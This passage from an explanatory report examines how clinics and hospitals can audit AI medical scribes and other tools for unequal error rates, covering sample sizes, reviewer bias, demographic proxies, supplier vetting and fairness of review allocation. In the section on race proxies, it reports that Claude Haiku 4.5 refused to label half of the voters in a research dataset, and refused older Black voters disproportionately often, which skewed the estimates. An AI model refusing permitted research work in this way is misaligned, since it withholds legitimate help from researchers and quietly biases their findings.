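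The AI judge can save more human ratings. In one of Kim's examples, 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 AI ratings were as precise as 200 human ratings, if the AI explained 70% of the variation in the human ratings. If it explained only 10%, AI ratings could save at most 10% of the human ratings, however many were used. If the AI judge performs poorly on the same speech as the scribe, it would therefore save the fewest human ratings for the group the clinic knows least about.

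### Many outputs from few people

The sample sizes above assume that each output is independent of the others, but the clinic's 60 notes might come from ten patients. With 30 outputs per person and a similarity ρ of 0.02, the earlier correction for repeated segments raises the requirement from 9,000 to about 14,200 outputs per group. Each further note from the same patient adds less information. At this ρ, 100 notes from one patient provide about as much information as 34 notes from 34 different patients, and no number of notes from one patient can provide more than 50 notes from 50 different patients would.

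*Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR* (Liu, Veliche and Peng, 2021) simulated what happens when an analyst ignores the correlation between utterances from the same speaker. The simulation used two groups of 100 speakers, with 50 utterances per speaker and no true difference between the groups. When speakers varied a lot, the standard analysis found a significant difference in 42.6% of simulations, compared with the 5% expected by chance. With 500 speakers per group and the same total number of utterances, the rate fell to 14.9%.

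The same mistake affected results on real recordings. In the standard analysis, a recogniser made significantly fewer errors for men than for women on one part of a widely used speech collection, and significantly fewer for women on another part. The two parts had only 40 and 33 speakers. When Liu and colleagues allowed for differences between individual speakers, neither result was significant.

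Even the *Careless Whisper* study was small for the gap it reported. If the true rates were 1.7% and 1.2%, and its 13,140 segments were independent, a study of that size would detect the difference about two times in three. If the segments were correlated with a ρ of 0.02, it would detect the difference slightly less than half the time.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a clustered standard error, which estimates the necessary correction from the data. This method works poorly with few sources. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 sources as the standard minimum, and many clinics treat fewer people with aphasia than that.

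When a group is too small, a finding of "no significant difference" is almost no evidence that the groups are the same. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test confirmed the same artificial disparity in about 95% of runs for groups of 120 but only about 9% for groups of five. The paper recommends treating such a small group as unresolved, reporting the smallest gap the audit could have detected, and using other evidence about how the system works. For the man with aphasia, that evidence could include published tests of the same recogniser on people with similar speech.

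### The reviewer as reference standard

A larger sample doesn't help if reviewers are better at finding one group's errors. Like the corrections in an edit log, the errors that an audit records depend on the catch rate as well as the true error rate. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors for speakers with aphasia and 85% for controls, because they too have trouble understanding aphasic speech. The true rates of 1.7% and 1.2% then become

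aphasia: 1.7% × 0.60 = 1.02%

controls: 1.2% × 0.85 = 1.02%.

The audit finds perfect equality. Checking ten times as many outputs would only make the clinic more certain of a false result.

The reference standard can be weaker for the speakers a recogniser serves worst. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) had three people independently transcribe requests to Amazon's Alexa. Two randomly chosen transcribers disagreed 37.3% of the time for the group on which the recogniser did worst, compared with 27.6% for everyone else. All three disagreed on 26.2% of the worst-served group's requests and 16.9% of the others.

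Transcribers' mistakes can bias the comparison in either direction. A reviewer who starts from the AI's draft may accept a wrong word, which understates the worst-served group's error rate. A transcriber who starts from scratch may mishear a word that the recogniser got right, which the audit then counts as an error, overstating that rate. A clinic therefore needs to know how its reviewers worked before it can guess the direction of the bias.

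Using AI-generated labels as the reference creates a different problem. *False Confidence* (2026) describes an audit of software that outlines neck bones in medical images. None of 63 tests for differences between groups was significant when the researchers scored the software's output against experts' outlines, but 11 were when they scored the same output against outlines from a related model. The two models had learned partly from the same expert outlines, so their outlines matched each other more closely than either set matched the experts'. This removed much of the random variation and made small differences look statistically reliable.

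A clinic can estimate its catch rates by having a second person independently check some of the same notes. If the first reviewer found 40 errors in a group's notes and the second found 30 of those 40, the second reviewer's catch rate is about 75%. Dividing a group's measured error rate by its catch rate gives an estimate of the true rate. But if some errors are hard for anyone to spot, both reviewers will miss them and the estimated catch rate will be too high. This is most likely for patients whom strangers find hard to understand. Going through some notes with the patient, or with someone who knows the patient well, would give a more reliable check.

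A statistical guarantee about which outputs get reviewed doesn't solve this problem. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method that keeps the share of errors escaping review below a chosen limit plus a small term, even if the model's confidence scores are poor. The method assumes that the human auditor is always correct. If 10% of errors escape review and reviewers catch only 60% of the rest, 46% of all errors remain. The limit also applies to all users combined, not to each group. In the worked example, 10% of the 125 errors is about 12, and all of them could be among the minority's 30 errors.

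### Measuring errors under targeted review

When a clinic directs its reviewers to risky notes, their findings no longer represent all the notes. Suppose a risk signal flags 100 of 1,000 notes. Reviewers check all 100 and find 20 errors. They also check 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find 2 errors. The combined error rate is 22 in 190, or 11.6%. This is far too high for the system as a whole, because flagged notes make up more than half of the checked notes but only a tenth of all notes.

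Inverse-probability weighting corrects the figure by counting each checked output as 1 divided by its chance of review. A flagged output was certain to be reviewed, so it counts once. Each of the others had a chance of 90 in 900, so it counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar outputs that nobody checked:

(20 × 1 + 2 × 10) / 1,000 = 4.0%.

By this estimate, half of the 40 errors were in outputs that the signal didn't flag, and 18 of those are still uncorrected. The estimate is rough because it depends on two errors in a sample of 90. A 95% interval runs from about 2% to 9%.

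Comparisons between groups need the same correction. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 outputs, 40 of them wrong, but the signal flags 100 outputs in the first group and 20 in the second. If a fifth of the flagged outputs are wrong in both groups and reviewers check only those, they will find 20 errors in the first group and 4 in the second. The second group will appear to have a fifth as many errors as the first, although both have 40. This could easily happen to the man with aphasia if the scribe's confidence stays high when it gets his words wrong.

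The weighting works only if every output has some chance of review. If unflagged outputs are never reviewed, the deployer can't tell from reviewers' records how many errors the signal misses. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more precise version of the method, which starts with an AI model's predictions of which outputs are wrong and corrects them using the weighted human checks. If the deployer knows each output's chance of review and that chance is never zero, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, though better predictions make it more precise.

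A very small chance of review satisfies this condition but is of little use. If reviewers check only 9 of the 900 unflagged outputs, each one gets a weight of 100, so finding a single error raises the estimated error rate from 2% to 12%. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) describes a common adjustment, which divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of outputs. This makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased, and it can't make up for how few outputs were reviewed.

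Records that a model doesn't flag can contain most of the errors that bias an analysis. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined how an AI model's mistakes in labelling LinkedIn records affected a statistical analysis. Among 350 records in a pilot audit, people found 62 that the model should have flagged and 8 that it had flagged wrongly. The missed records accounted for an estimated 91% of the bias in the results, though the interval was wide (58% to 99%). By that estimate, rechecking only the flagged records would have missed most of the bias.

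A deployer that directs review by risk therefore has to keep some random review, but it can sample groups at different rates. In the worked example, if the clinic drew 50 notes at random from each group instead of 100 from everyone, the chance that the minority's sampled notes contained no error would fall from nearly 75% to about 5%. The clinic can then use the weights to restore each group to its proper share when calculating its overall error rate.

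### Self-reported and recorded group membership

So far, the clinic has known who belongs to each group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) reports that most institutions auditing their systems lack complete demographic data. Some institutions never collected it, some people decline to give it, and records can be inconsistent. The law may also restrict what a deployer can collect.

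Tomar found that in 37% of comparisons, hiding some of these data changed which method an audit recommended for reducing bias. Rerunning the audit with complete data but different random choices changed the recommendation in 54%. This offers only limited reassurance about missing data, because Tomar hid the data only while building the models and still used everyone's true group to measure the results, which a clinic with missing records can't do.

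Asking people is the most direct way to learn which group they belong to. It works well for language or a known speech disorder if patients are willing to answer, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. Using diagnoses from medical records has a similar weakness, since it leaves out people who haven't been diagnosed.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* shows how much missing records can shrink an audit. Anterior had 7,166 reviewed cases but could use only 920 to compare error rates by race, because it relied on race being stated in the clinical documents. Its power to detect a gap of 5 percentage points was 51% for race and almost 100% for sex. After the company adjusted for the type of treatment, the interval for race extended beyond 5 points, and it called the result inconclusive. Even a more precise result might have missed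 an important difference, because the error rate in this comparison was about 7%, and a gap just under 5 points could mean that one group had a much higher error rate than the other. The company also combined all non-white patients into one group, which could hide a problem affecting only some of them.

### Guessing the group from a name and address

A deployer without this information can infer it from a proxy. In the United States, a standard method for inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It calculates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from how common their surname is in each group and where members of each group live.

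Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually shrink the measured gap. Suppose 70% of the people labelled as the minority really belong to it, and so do 5% of the people labelled as the majority. With true error rates of 6% and 1%, the audit finds

minority: 0.70 × 6% + 0.30 × 1% = 4.5%

majority: 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.25%.

The measured gap falls from 5 percentage points to 3.25, which also makes it harder to detect. This assumes that people with the wrong label have the usual error rate for their true group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) explains that if they don't, the measured gap can be too small or too large. Xin, Hooker and Huang found distortions in both directions when they compared inferred and self-reported race in data on car insurance prices (*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, 2026). They also cite a 2022 result by Kallus and colleagues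 that a proxy alone generally can't determine the size of the gap, only a range of possible sizes.

The loss can be large. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested BISG on voters in North Carolina, who state their race when they register. The true gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular way of using BISG estimated it at 24.1 points, while BIRDiE, a method introduced in the paper, estimated it at 48.5.

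BIRDiE assumes that a surname gives no further information about the outcome once race and place of residence are known. That may be reasonable for party registration but is doubtful for speech recognition. The US census category "Asian" includes people with Indian surnames and people with Chinese surnames, and a recogniser may have quite different error rates for the two groups because of their accents. McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories are a problem and suggest using information about more specific ethnic groups.

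Language models can now guess race from names more accurately than BISG. In Dasanaike (2026), *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, the best accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 68.2% for BISG. BISG also tended to label minority residents of wealthier neighbourhoods as White, which the language models did less.

More accurate labels don't guarantee a better estimate of the gap. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) compared language models with older tools for predicting race on nearly 20,000 North Carolina voters, and found that the choice of statistical method mattered more than the choice of tool. Assigning each voter to the most likely race understated the racial gap in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%, whichever tool they used. The statistical method BIRDiE, using ordinary BISG probabilities, came within about one percentage point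 of the true gap.

Refusals created a further error. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half of the voters. It was right about 89.3% of those, but it refused to label older Black voters disproportionately often. Using its labels, Pipal and colleagues would have estimated the age gap between White and Black voters at about 10 years instead of 4.

All of these tools estimate race, ethnicity or gender. None could be used to identify the man with aphasia, because his name and address don't indicate how he speaks.

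### Comparing features of the input

A clinic can compare its notes by measurable features, such as the length of pauses, the amount of background noise or the language of a question, without guessing people's demographics. These features may be closer to the cause of the errors. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that dialect can be more relevant to a system's performance than a demographic category, although a legal audit may need the category.

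The danger is choosing a feature that identifies the group but not the errors. Pauses were nearly such a feature in Koenecke and colleagues' recordings, so comparing recordings with long pauses to those with short ones would be a weak test of whether the scribe works badly for people with aphasia.

An audit that uses the wrong features may give no warning. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a program that tries to identify the cause of a disparity in synthetic patient data. The program was correct in all 144 cases when it used the right features. With the wrong ones, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model had caused the disparity, and nothing in its output indicated a failure.

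### Searching for clusters of errors

Software can also group similar inputs without demographic labels and look for groups with poor results. Dheram and colleagues compared this with a geographic proxy, which picked out speakers in postal areas where at least 75% of residents belonged to one demographic category. These speakers made up 0.8% of the data, and their word error rate was 41.7% higher than everyone else's.

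The automatic method converted each speaker's voice into a set of numbers and sorted the speakers into 50 clusters of similar voices. The clusters on which the recogniser was least confident made up 10% of the data and had a word error rate 65% higher than the rest. The two figures come from different datasets, but the automatic method apparently found a larger group with a larger gap in error rate. However, it ranked the clusters by the recogniser's confidence, so it could miss a group whose speech the recogniser transcribes wrongly but with high confidence.

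*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups the software found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex and race. The groups the software found were most strongly associated with how the X-ray was taken, and much less with who the patient was.

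The worst group, with 61% accuracy, consisted mainly of images that the model had labelled as showing an enlarged heart. The search used the model's own predictions to form the groups, so this result partly reflects the model's tendency to raise too many false alarms. Knowing this is useful to an engineer, but it doesn't identify patients who need extra review. Other groups had no clear explanation, even with more than 80 kinds of recorded information. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also raises the concern that groups found this way may mean little to clinicians.

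Searching through many groups also produces false findings. If a clinic tests 50 clusters of voices at the 5% significance level, it should expect two or three to look worse by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested a safeguard that searches for patterns in one part of the data and reports only those that recur in the rest. In 23% of simulations with 41 candidate patterns, none of them real, the search selected at least one. Requiring patterns to recur reduced this to 8.5%.

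Splitting the data leaves fewer examples for detecting real differences. With 115 to 160 examples in total, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed a true gap of 5 to 15 percentage points in fewer than 10% of simulations. It reached a detection rate of about 80% only when the gap was at least 36 points. A clinic that used this method on a few hundred notes would probably miss the five-point gap in the worked example, even though the minority's error rate is six times the majority's.

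## What deployers find out in practice

A large hospital group writes enough notes to detect even small differences in error rates between patient groups, and a small clinic could detect a large difference in a year or so. Few published evaluations test for such differences. Most of what deployers know about their scribes comes from suppliers, their own staff's edits and comments, and occasional complaints, which could all miss the man with aphasia.

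### How many hospitals test their AI tools

The best survey figures come from US hospitals and cover predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of getting worse. Nong and colleagues published the main study in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. MedTech Dive reports that about 65% of the hospitals surveyed in 2023 used such models, and that 61% of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own data. Only 44% had checked for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

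Hospitals were more likely to test if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built the models themselves. A small clinic that buys a ready-made AI scribe has none of these advantages. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues suggest possible reasons for not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill and the belief that nobody requires testing.

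A hospital can count as having tested for bias after checking only some of its models. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found in the next year's survey that most hospitals evaluated predictive AI for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for most or all of their models. The word "bias" is also vague, so a hospital that compared men with women could truthfully answer yes without knowing how well its models work for patients with speech disorders.

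These figures probably overstate how much hospitals know about their scribes, because predictive models are easier to test. If a model predicts that a patient will return within a month, the hospital only has to wait a month to find out whether it was right. To test a scribe, someone has to check its notes against a recording or ask the people who were there. Predictive models are also now less common in hospitals than tools that generate text and other content, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, which uses a survey from 2025.

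### What suppliers have to show before a sale

A deployer has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the Canadian province used that opportunity. Supply Ontario, its purchasing agency, scored bids from scribe companies and approved 20 of them to sell to doctors and other health workers. It awarded up to 530 points, including these:

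| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |

A company needed 371 points in total, with no minimum on any single criterion. It could therefore score zero for both accuracy and bias, lose only 30 points, and still win approval.

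To score accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every company the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented something, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

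Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, and the test probably made the scribes look more accurate than they are. The companies ran the recordings on their own premises, so they could have run them several times and submitted the best result, although they had to sign a statement that the notes were unedited. The evaluators still documented errors in the notes from all 20 companies. Supply Ontario knew about these errors when it approved the products, so more testing alone would not have kept the products off the list.

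The agency knew much less about bias. It asked each company to describe its processes for limiting bias but didn't ask for test results, so the average score of 6 out of 10 measures the quality of the descriptions. The Auditor General names accents as one likely source of errors, but two recordings can't cover the range of accents or speech disorders in a province.

Supply Ontario has agreed to require bias test results and set minimum scores in future, but it rejected the advice to give accuracy and bias more weight. The minimum scores are probably the more important change. Even if accuracy were worth 20% of the points, a company could make up for poor notes with a strong local presence, but a minimum score would exclude that company.

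England also relies on suppliers' own statements. In January 2026, NHS England published a list of 19 scribe companies that had certified themselves as meeting its core requirements, according to Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care* (2026).

The same Ontario audit examined the province's plan to use facial recognition to check people's identity before they use government services online. In a 2022 report, the supplier described its own test group of 214 people as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. The responsible ministry didn't follow this up, and at the time of the audit it had no plan to test more widely or to monitor for bias after launch.

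The ministry has since told the auditors that it is testing with more diverse users and that people can verify their identity in person instead. The auditors haven't checked these claims yet. An in-person alternative is a better safeguard here than it would be for an AI scribe, because people know at once when the software rejects their faces, while a patient gets no such signal when a scribe puts a false sentence in his record.

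### What hospitals measure after they adopt a scribe

In *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), Ekstrom, a doctor at Singapore General Hospital, found six independently peer-reviewed evaluations of scribes in routine use that gave enough detail to compare. Five measured time savings and clinician satisfaction with objective data or established questionnaires. None compared results by patients' language or demographic group, or by how complicated the visit was. Ekstrom writes that most published evaluations have looked mainly at English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, and that there is little evidence on visits with interpreters or in several languages.

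Ekstrom alone chose the six and presents them as an illustration, so they don't represent the whole field. Hospitals may also have made comparisons they never published. But the sample includes one of the largest deployments, at the American health system Kaiser Permanente, where 7,260 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 14 months, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

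A deployer of that size could measure differences that a clinic can't. If people with aphasia made 0.6% of Kaiser's visits, matching their share of the US population, they made about 15,000. Detecting a gap as small as Whisper's in 2023 takes about 9,000 notes from each group. At ten minutes per note, checking 18,000 notes against recordings would take 3,000 hours. Ekstrom cites a report that scribes saved Kaiser's physicians nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks. The comparison would have taken less than a fifth of that time, but Kaiser could have done it only if it had kept the recordings and knew which patients had aphasia.

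The NHS also emphasised time when it promoted scribes in January 2026. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) quotes the NHS evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, which found a 23.5% increase in direct interaction with patients, appointments 8.2% shorter, and two to three minutes saved per consultation. Averages like these can hide a group for whom the scribe saves no time. If a clinician has to rewrite most of the note for a patient with dysarthria, the extra minutes barely change an average that includes thousands of faster visits.

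Researchers know little more than the hospitals do about which patients AI scribes exclude or disadvantage. In September 2026, a University of Edinburgh team reviewed 27 papers on how health services introduce scribes, and only 13 reported new data. The team considers the question largely unanswered, according to Medical Economics.

### Signatures, edits and comments from staff

After launch, a clinic's largest source of information is the clinicians who sign the notes. A signature is weak evidence that a clinician checked the note. Ontario gave doctors guidelines for checking drafts but didn't require them to confirm in the software that they had done so. Medical Economics reports that the University of California, San Francisco, where about 70% of physicians use a scribe, has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it. Edits are more informative, but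 they reveal only the errors that clinicians notice, and they mix corrections with changes of style.

Some scribes also let clinicians send comments about a particular note. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied these comments at a large US hospital system. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used one company's scribe in 50,123 visits and left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred visits. Only 55 of the 470 physicians left any comments, and one of them wrote 151.

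Dai and colleagues used software to sort the comments by topic and set aside 77 that were unrelated to safety. Of the remaining 390, the largest group (18.5%) concerned medication, such as wrong doses and misspelled drug names. Another 17.2% concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented often. A manager who took the comments at face value might conclude that the scribe was unusually bad at sleep medicine, but the high share may only reflect how diligently that specialist reported problems.

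The 390 comments include complaints about layout and missing phone numbers, so they aren't all reports of dangerous errors, but undercounting is a much bigger problem. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, physicians who were asked to rate drafts found omissions in 18% of them. At that rate, 50,123 visits would produce about 9,000 notes with omissions. The two hospital systems may differ, but Dai and colleagues warn that a lack of comments doesn't mean there were no problems, since physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

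The study doesn't break the comments down by patient group. A comparison between groups would be misleading, because errors in a patient's notes are counted only if the physician writes comments, and few do. If the man with aphasia sees one of the 415 physicians who never commented, his notes add nothing to the count, however bad they are.

Comments can still help a clinic decide which notes to check. About 9.5% of them concerned statements attributed to the wrong person or confusion over who was in the room, including mix-ups between a patient's history and a caregiver's. Patients with aphasia or dementia often bring someone who speaks for them, so this fault could affect them more than others. A clinic that received a few such comments could check a sample of notes from visits with a companion to estimate how often the fault occurs, since the comments alone don't show its frequency.

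### Errors that patients find

Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, began looking into AI scribes after people told its local branches about errors in their records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026), draws on a commissioned poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. Several of those who wrote in described errors that they had noticed and the health professional had missed.

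*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives examples. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Another summary recorded a doctor advising a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

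These accounts show that serious errors get past clinicians' checks in ordinary use, but they come from 44 volunteers, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Healthwatch England also says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

To report an error, a patient has to know what the note says, recognise the mistake and explain it to someone. Many don't know that a scribe was in use. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Most of them may not have encountered one, but the survey of British general practitioners implies that scribes are used in about a quarter of their consultations, so some of the 90% probably had their visit recorded without realising it.

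Patients with medical knowledge find errors more easily. One patient who spotted a false diagnosis worked in healthcare. Staff eventually corrected the diagnosis but told the patient it was a typo. If they also logged it as a typo, the complaint would never appear in the clinic's count of AI errors.

In another account, a patient with a communication disability read their AI-written notes on the NHS app and found that they weren't "my recollection of events or what I intended to say". Their speech therapist had already written to the practice twice about the adjustments the patient needed. This patient could read the notes and describe what was wrong, but someone with more severe aphasia might be unable to do either. A clinic that relied on complaints could then wrongly assume that person was satisfied.

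In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the content's accuracy. Healthwatch England suggests that such a commitment could reduce the extra risk for people with speech differences, regional accents or limited English. It might if it led clinicians to check more carefully, but NHS England already requires a check of every note, and the errors in these accounts still got through.

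### Audits from outside

An outside auditor can look for errors that neither staff nor patients have reported. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) recounts an example from the audit by Fox and colleagues. A clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the note recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. The clinician might have caught the error while signing the note, but a later reader with only the note would have had no reason to doubt it.

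That consultation, like many of the others, was a test scenario. Invented scenarios let auditors publish the details without exposing patients, and everyone can agree on what happened. But they include only the speakers the auditors thought of. An actor can read scripted pauses but will find it much harder to imitate the unfinished words and unusual word order of real aphasia.

Ontario's auditors instead examined the documents behind a purchase. Their report led to promises of change, but the process is slow. The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years, notes the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, and an AI scribe may have changed many times by then.

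Koenecke and colleagues propose auditing medical scribes in a way closer to how medical devices are monitored after they go on sale. They want auditors to collect medical speech from a realistic range of patients and clinicians, use measures beyond word error rate, and ask both groups what they need from the notes. This would help small clinics most, since none could collect enough recordings of people with aphasia on its own.

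### Anterior's test of its own software

Anterior sells software for prior authorization, in which an American insurer decides whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. The software reads the patient's documents and the insurer's guideline, then recommends either approving the request or passing it to a human, never refusing it. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* is a rare published comparison of error rates between groups in a live system, although it comes from the developer, not an insurer that bought the product.

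Anterior used 7,166 real cases under 27 guidelines, all handled by a single version of the software. Trained nurses had decided each case from the same documents, and their decisions served as the reference standard. The company accepted gaps of up to 5 percentage points between two groups' error rates, and called the groups equivalent only if the whole 95% interval for the gap lay within that margin.

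| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | −1.7 to 0.7 |
| Lower and higher income, judged by type of insurance | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | −2.6 to 2.8 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | −4.8 to 3.7 |

The margin is wide for a system that is wrong about 6% of the time, but the data for sex and age are much more precise than the margin requires. In both comparisons, one group's error rate is unlikely to be more than about a third higher than the other's. The income comparison is less precise, and the race comparison became inconclusive once Anterior adjusted for the guideline.

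The equal rates for women and men could still hide a difference, because Anterior added together two kinds of error. When the software passes on a case that the nurse would have approved, the patient may wait longer for treatment. When it approves a case that the nurse would have questioned, the patient usually gets the treatment sooner. If the software made the first kind of error in 4% of women's cases and the second in 2%, and the reverse for men, both groups would have an error rate of 6%, but women would face most of the delays.

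Anterior didn't compare patients by disability or language, and for software that reads documents, other groups may matter more. Many files arrive as faxes or scans, and some run to hundreds of pages, so the worst-served patients may be those who have long illnesses or whose doctors send barely legible copies. The company could have compared cases by length and scan quality without any demographic data.

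The company also chose the margin, the groups and the reference standard for a test of its own product. The test is more credible because the company disclosed these choices and reported the inconclusive comparison. An insurer that relied on the result would still be trusting the seller, but it could repeat the comparison with fairly little effort because its own staff review cases and the documents remain on file.

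### Deleted recordings, suppliers and updates

A clinic that uses an AI scribe no longer has that complete file once it deletes the recording. But NHS England lets clinics keep audio for monitoring, so the clinic could ask some patients for permission to keep their recordings for a month, have someone compare the recordings with the notes, and then delete the recordings.

For a small group, that would mean keeping nearly every recording. The clinic in the earlier example writes only 60 notes a year for people with aphasia, so it would have to ask almost all of them but only a few of its other patients. The patients who stand to gain most from the audit would therefore give up the most privacy. Some may refuse, and others may have trouble understanding what they are agreeing to.

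The supplier holds much of the other evidence. In the Davis pilot, the company could provide edit data for only about an eighth of the notes. The Edinburgh review reports that many scribes run on language models whose training data and biases are opaque to users. Before signing, a buyer can ask for edit data, notice of updates and error rates by group, but a single clinic has little bargaining power. Ekstrom suggests that suppliers publish results for different groups as a routine condition of deployment, so that customers don't each have to negotiate for them.

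Clinics often can't identify the patients they need to compare, because nobody records accents and a mild speech disorder may never be diagnosed. But sometimes the information exists and nobody uses it. The patient who wrote to Healthwatch England had a "communication passport" describing their needs, as well as the therapist's two letters. A practice that entered such letters in a searchable field could find these patients' notes in minutes. It could also find most visits with a professional interpreter, since someone has to book one.

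Updates can make even a careful audit obsolete. The comments that Dai and colleagues studied span 16 months, long enough for a supplier to change its speech recogniser more than once. Anterior's results apply to the one version it tested. A deployer that can't prevent updates can check for their effects by regularly running the scribe on a small set of recordings from volunteers who have aphasia, dysarthria or strong accents. It may not need the supplier's help for this, since Rabotin and colleagues tested two commercial scribes by playing recordings to them.

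The set would need new recordings from time to time, because replaying old problem cases can't reveal new failures, as the retest of Whisper showed.

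## Whether unequal review is fair and lawful

A clinic may hesitate to give patients with speech impairments more of its reviewers' time, even if it knows that its AI scribe makes more errors for them. If the budget is fixed, extra review for these patients leaves less for others. It can also take up these patients' time or reduce their privacy. The law treats extra help for disabled people quite differently from extra help for one race.

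### Four ways to divide the same hours

Suppose a clinic uses an AI scribe and has 12 hours to review 200 notes, 100 for fluent speakers and 100 for patients with speech impairments. The scribe gets 20 of the fluent speakers' notes wrong and 30 of the other group's. An hour of review corrects 1.5 notes for fluent speakers but only one for patients with speech impairments, because the reviewer has to go back to the patient. After ten corrections for patients with speech impairments, further review corrects no more of their notes, because nobody can still establish what the patients said.

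Four standards of fairness lead to four different allocations:

| Standard | Hours: fluent, impaired | Wrong notes: fluent | Wrong notes: impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same review for each person | 6, 6 | 11 | 24 | 35 |
| Same residual error rate for each group | 0, 10 (2 unused) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fewest errors in total | 12, 0 | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| Priority for the worst-off | 2, 10 | 17 | 20 | 37 |

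Checking time matters to patients only as a means to a correct record, even though dividing it equally looks impartial. Here, equal time leaves three more wrong notes overall than the minimum the clinic could achieve, and four more among patients with speech impairments than if the clinic gave them priority.

If the clinic must equalize error rates, it has to stop checking after ten hours and leave its last two unused. By then, the group with speech impairments has 20 wrong notes, the same number that fluent speakers have without review. Correcting any fluent speaker's note would make the rates unequal again, so three notes that could have been corrected stay wrong, which benefits nobody.

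Philosophers call this levelling down: reaching equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit used it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If equality is good in itself, he argued, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point out that many methods for equalising a model's performance between groups work partly by making it worse for the group it served best. An egalitarian can reply that equality is only one of several things that matter, and spend the two hours on fluent speakers. That is sensible, but the reason for doing so is then something other than equality.

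To minimise total errors, the clinic would spend all 12 hours on fluent speakers and check none of the other group's notes. The objection is that this rule disregards who has the errors. The problem is worse if many clinics follow the rule, because speech that is slow to check in one clinic will be slow to check in every clinic, so they would all neglect the same people. Minimising total errors conflicts with helping the worse-served group only because an hour of review corrects fewer of that group's notes. In the earlier worked example, where reviewers caught 80% of everyone's errors, checking all of the minority's outputs minimised both total errors and the minority's errors.

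Parfit proposed the priority view as an alternative to equality. It holds that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. It never favours leaving review hours unused, because it doesn't treat the gap between groups as bad in itself. Compared with minimising total errors, it corrects ten more notes for patients with speech impairments and 15 fewer for fluent speakers. That is worthwhile only if a correction for the worse-served group counts at least 1.5 times as much, and the priority view doesn't specify how much more it should count. The view also applies to people, not groups. A fluent patient whose note lists the wrong heart drug is worse off than a patient with aphasia whose note misspells a street name, so applying the view requires considering the harm from each error as well as who tends to have errors.

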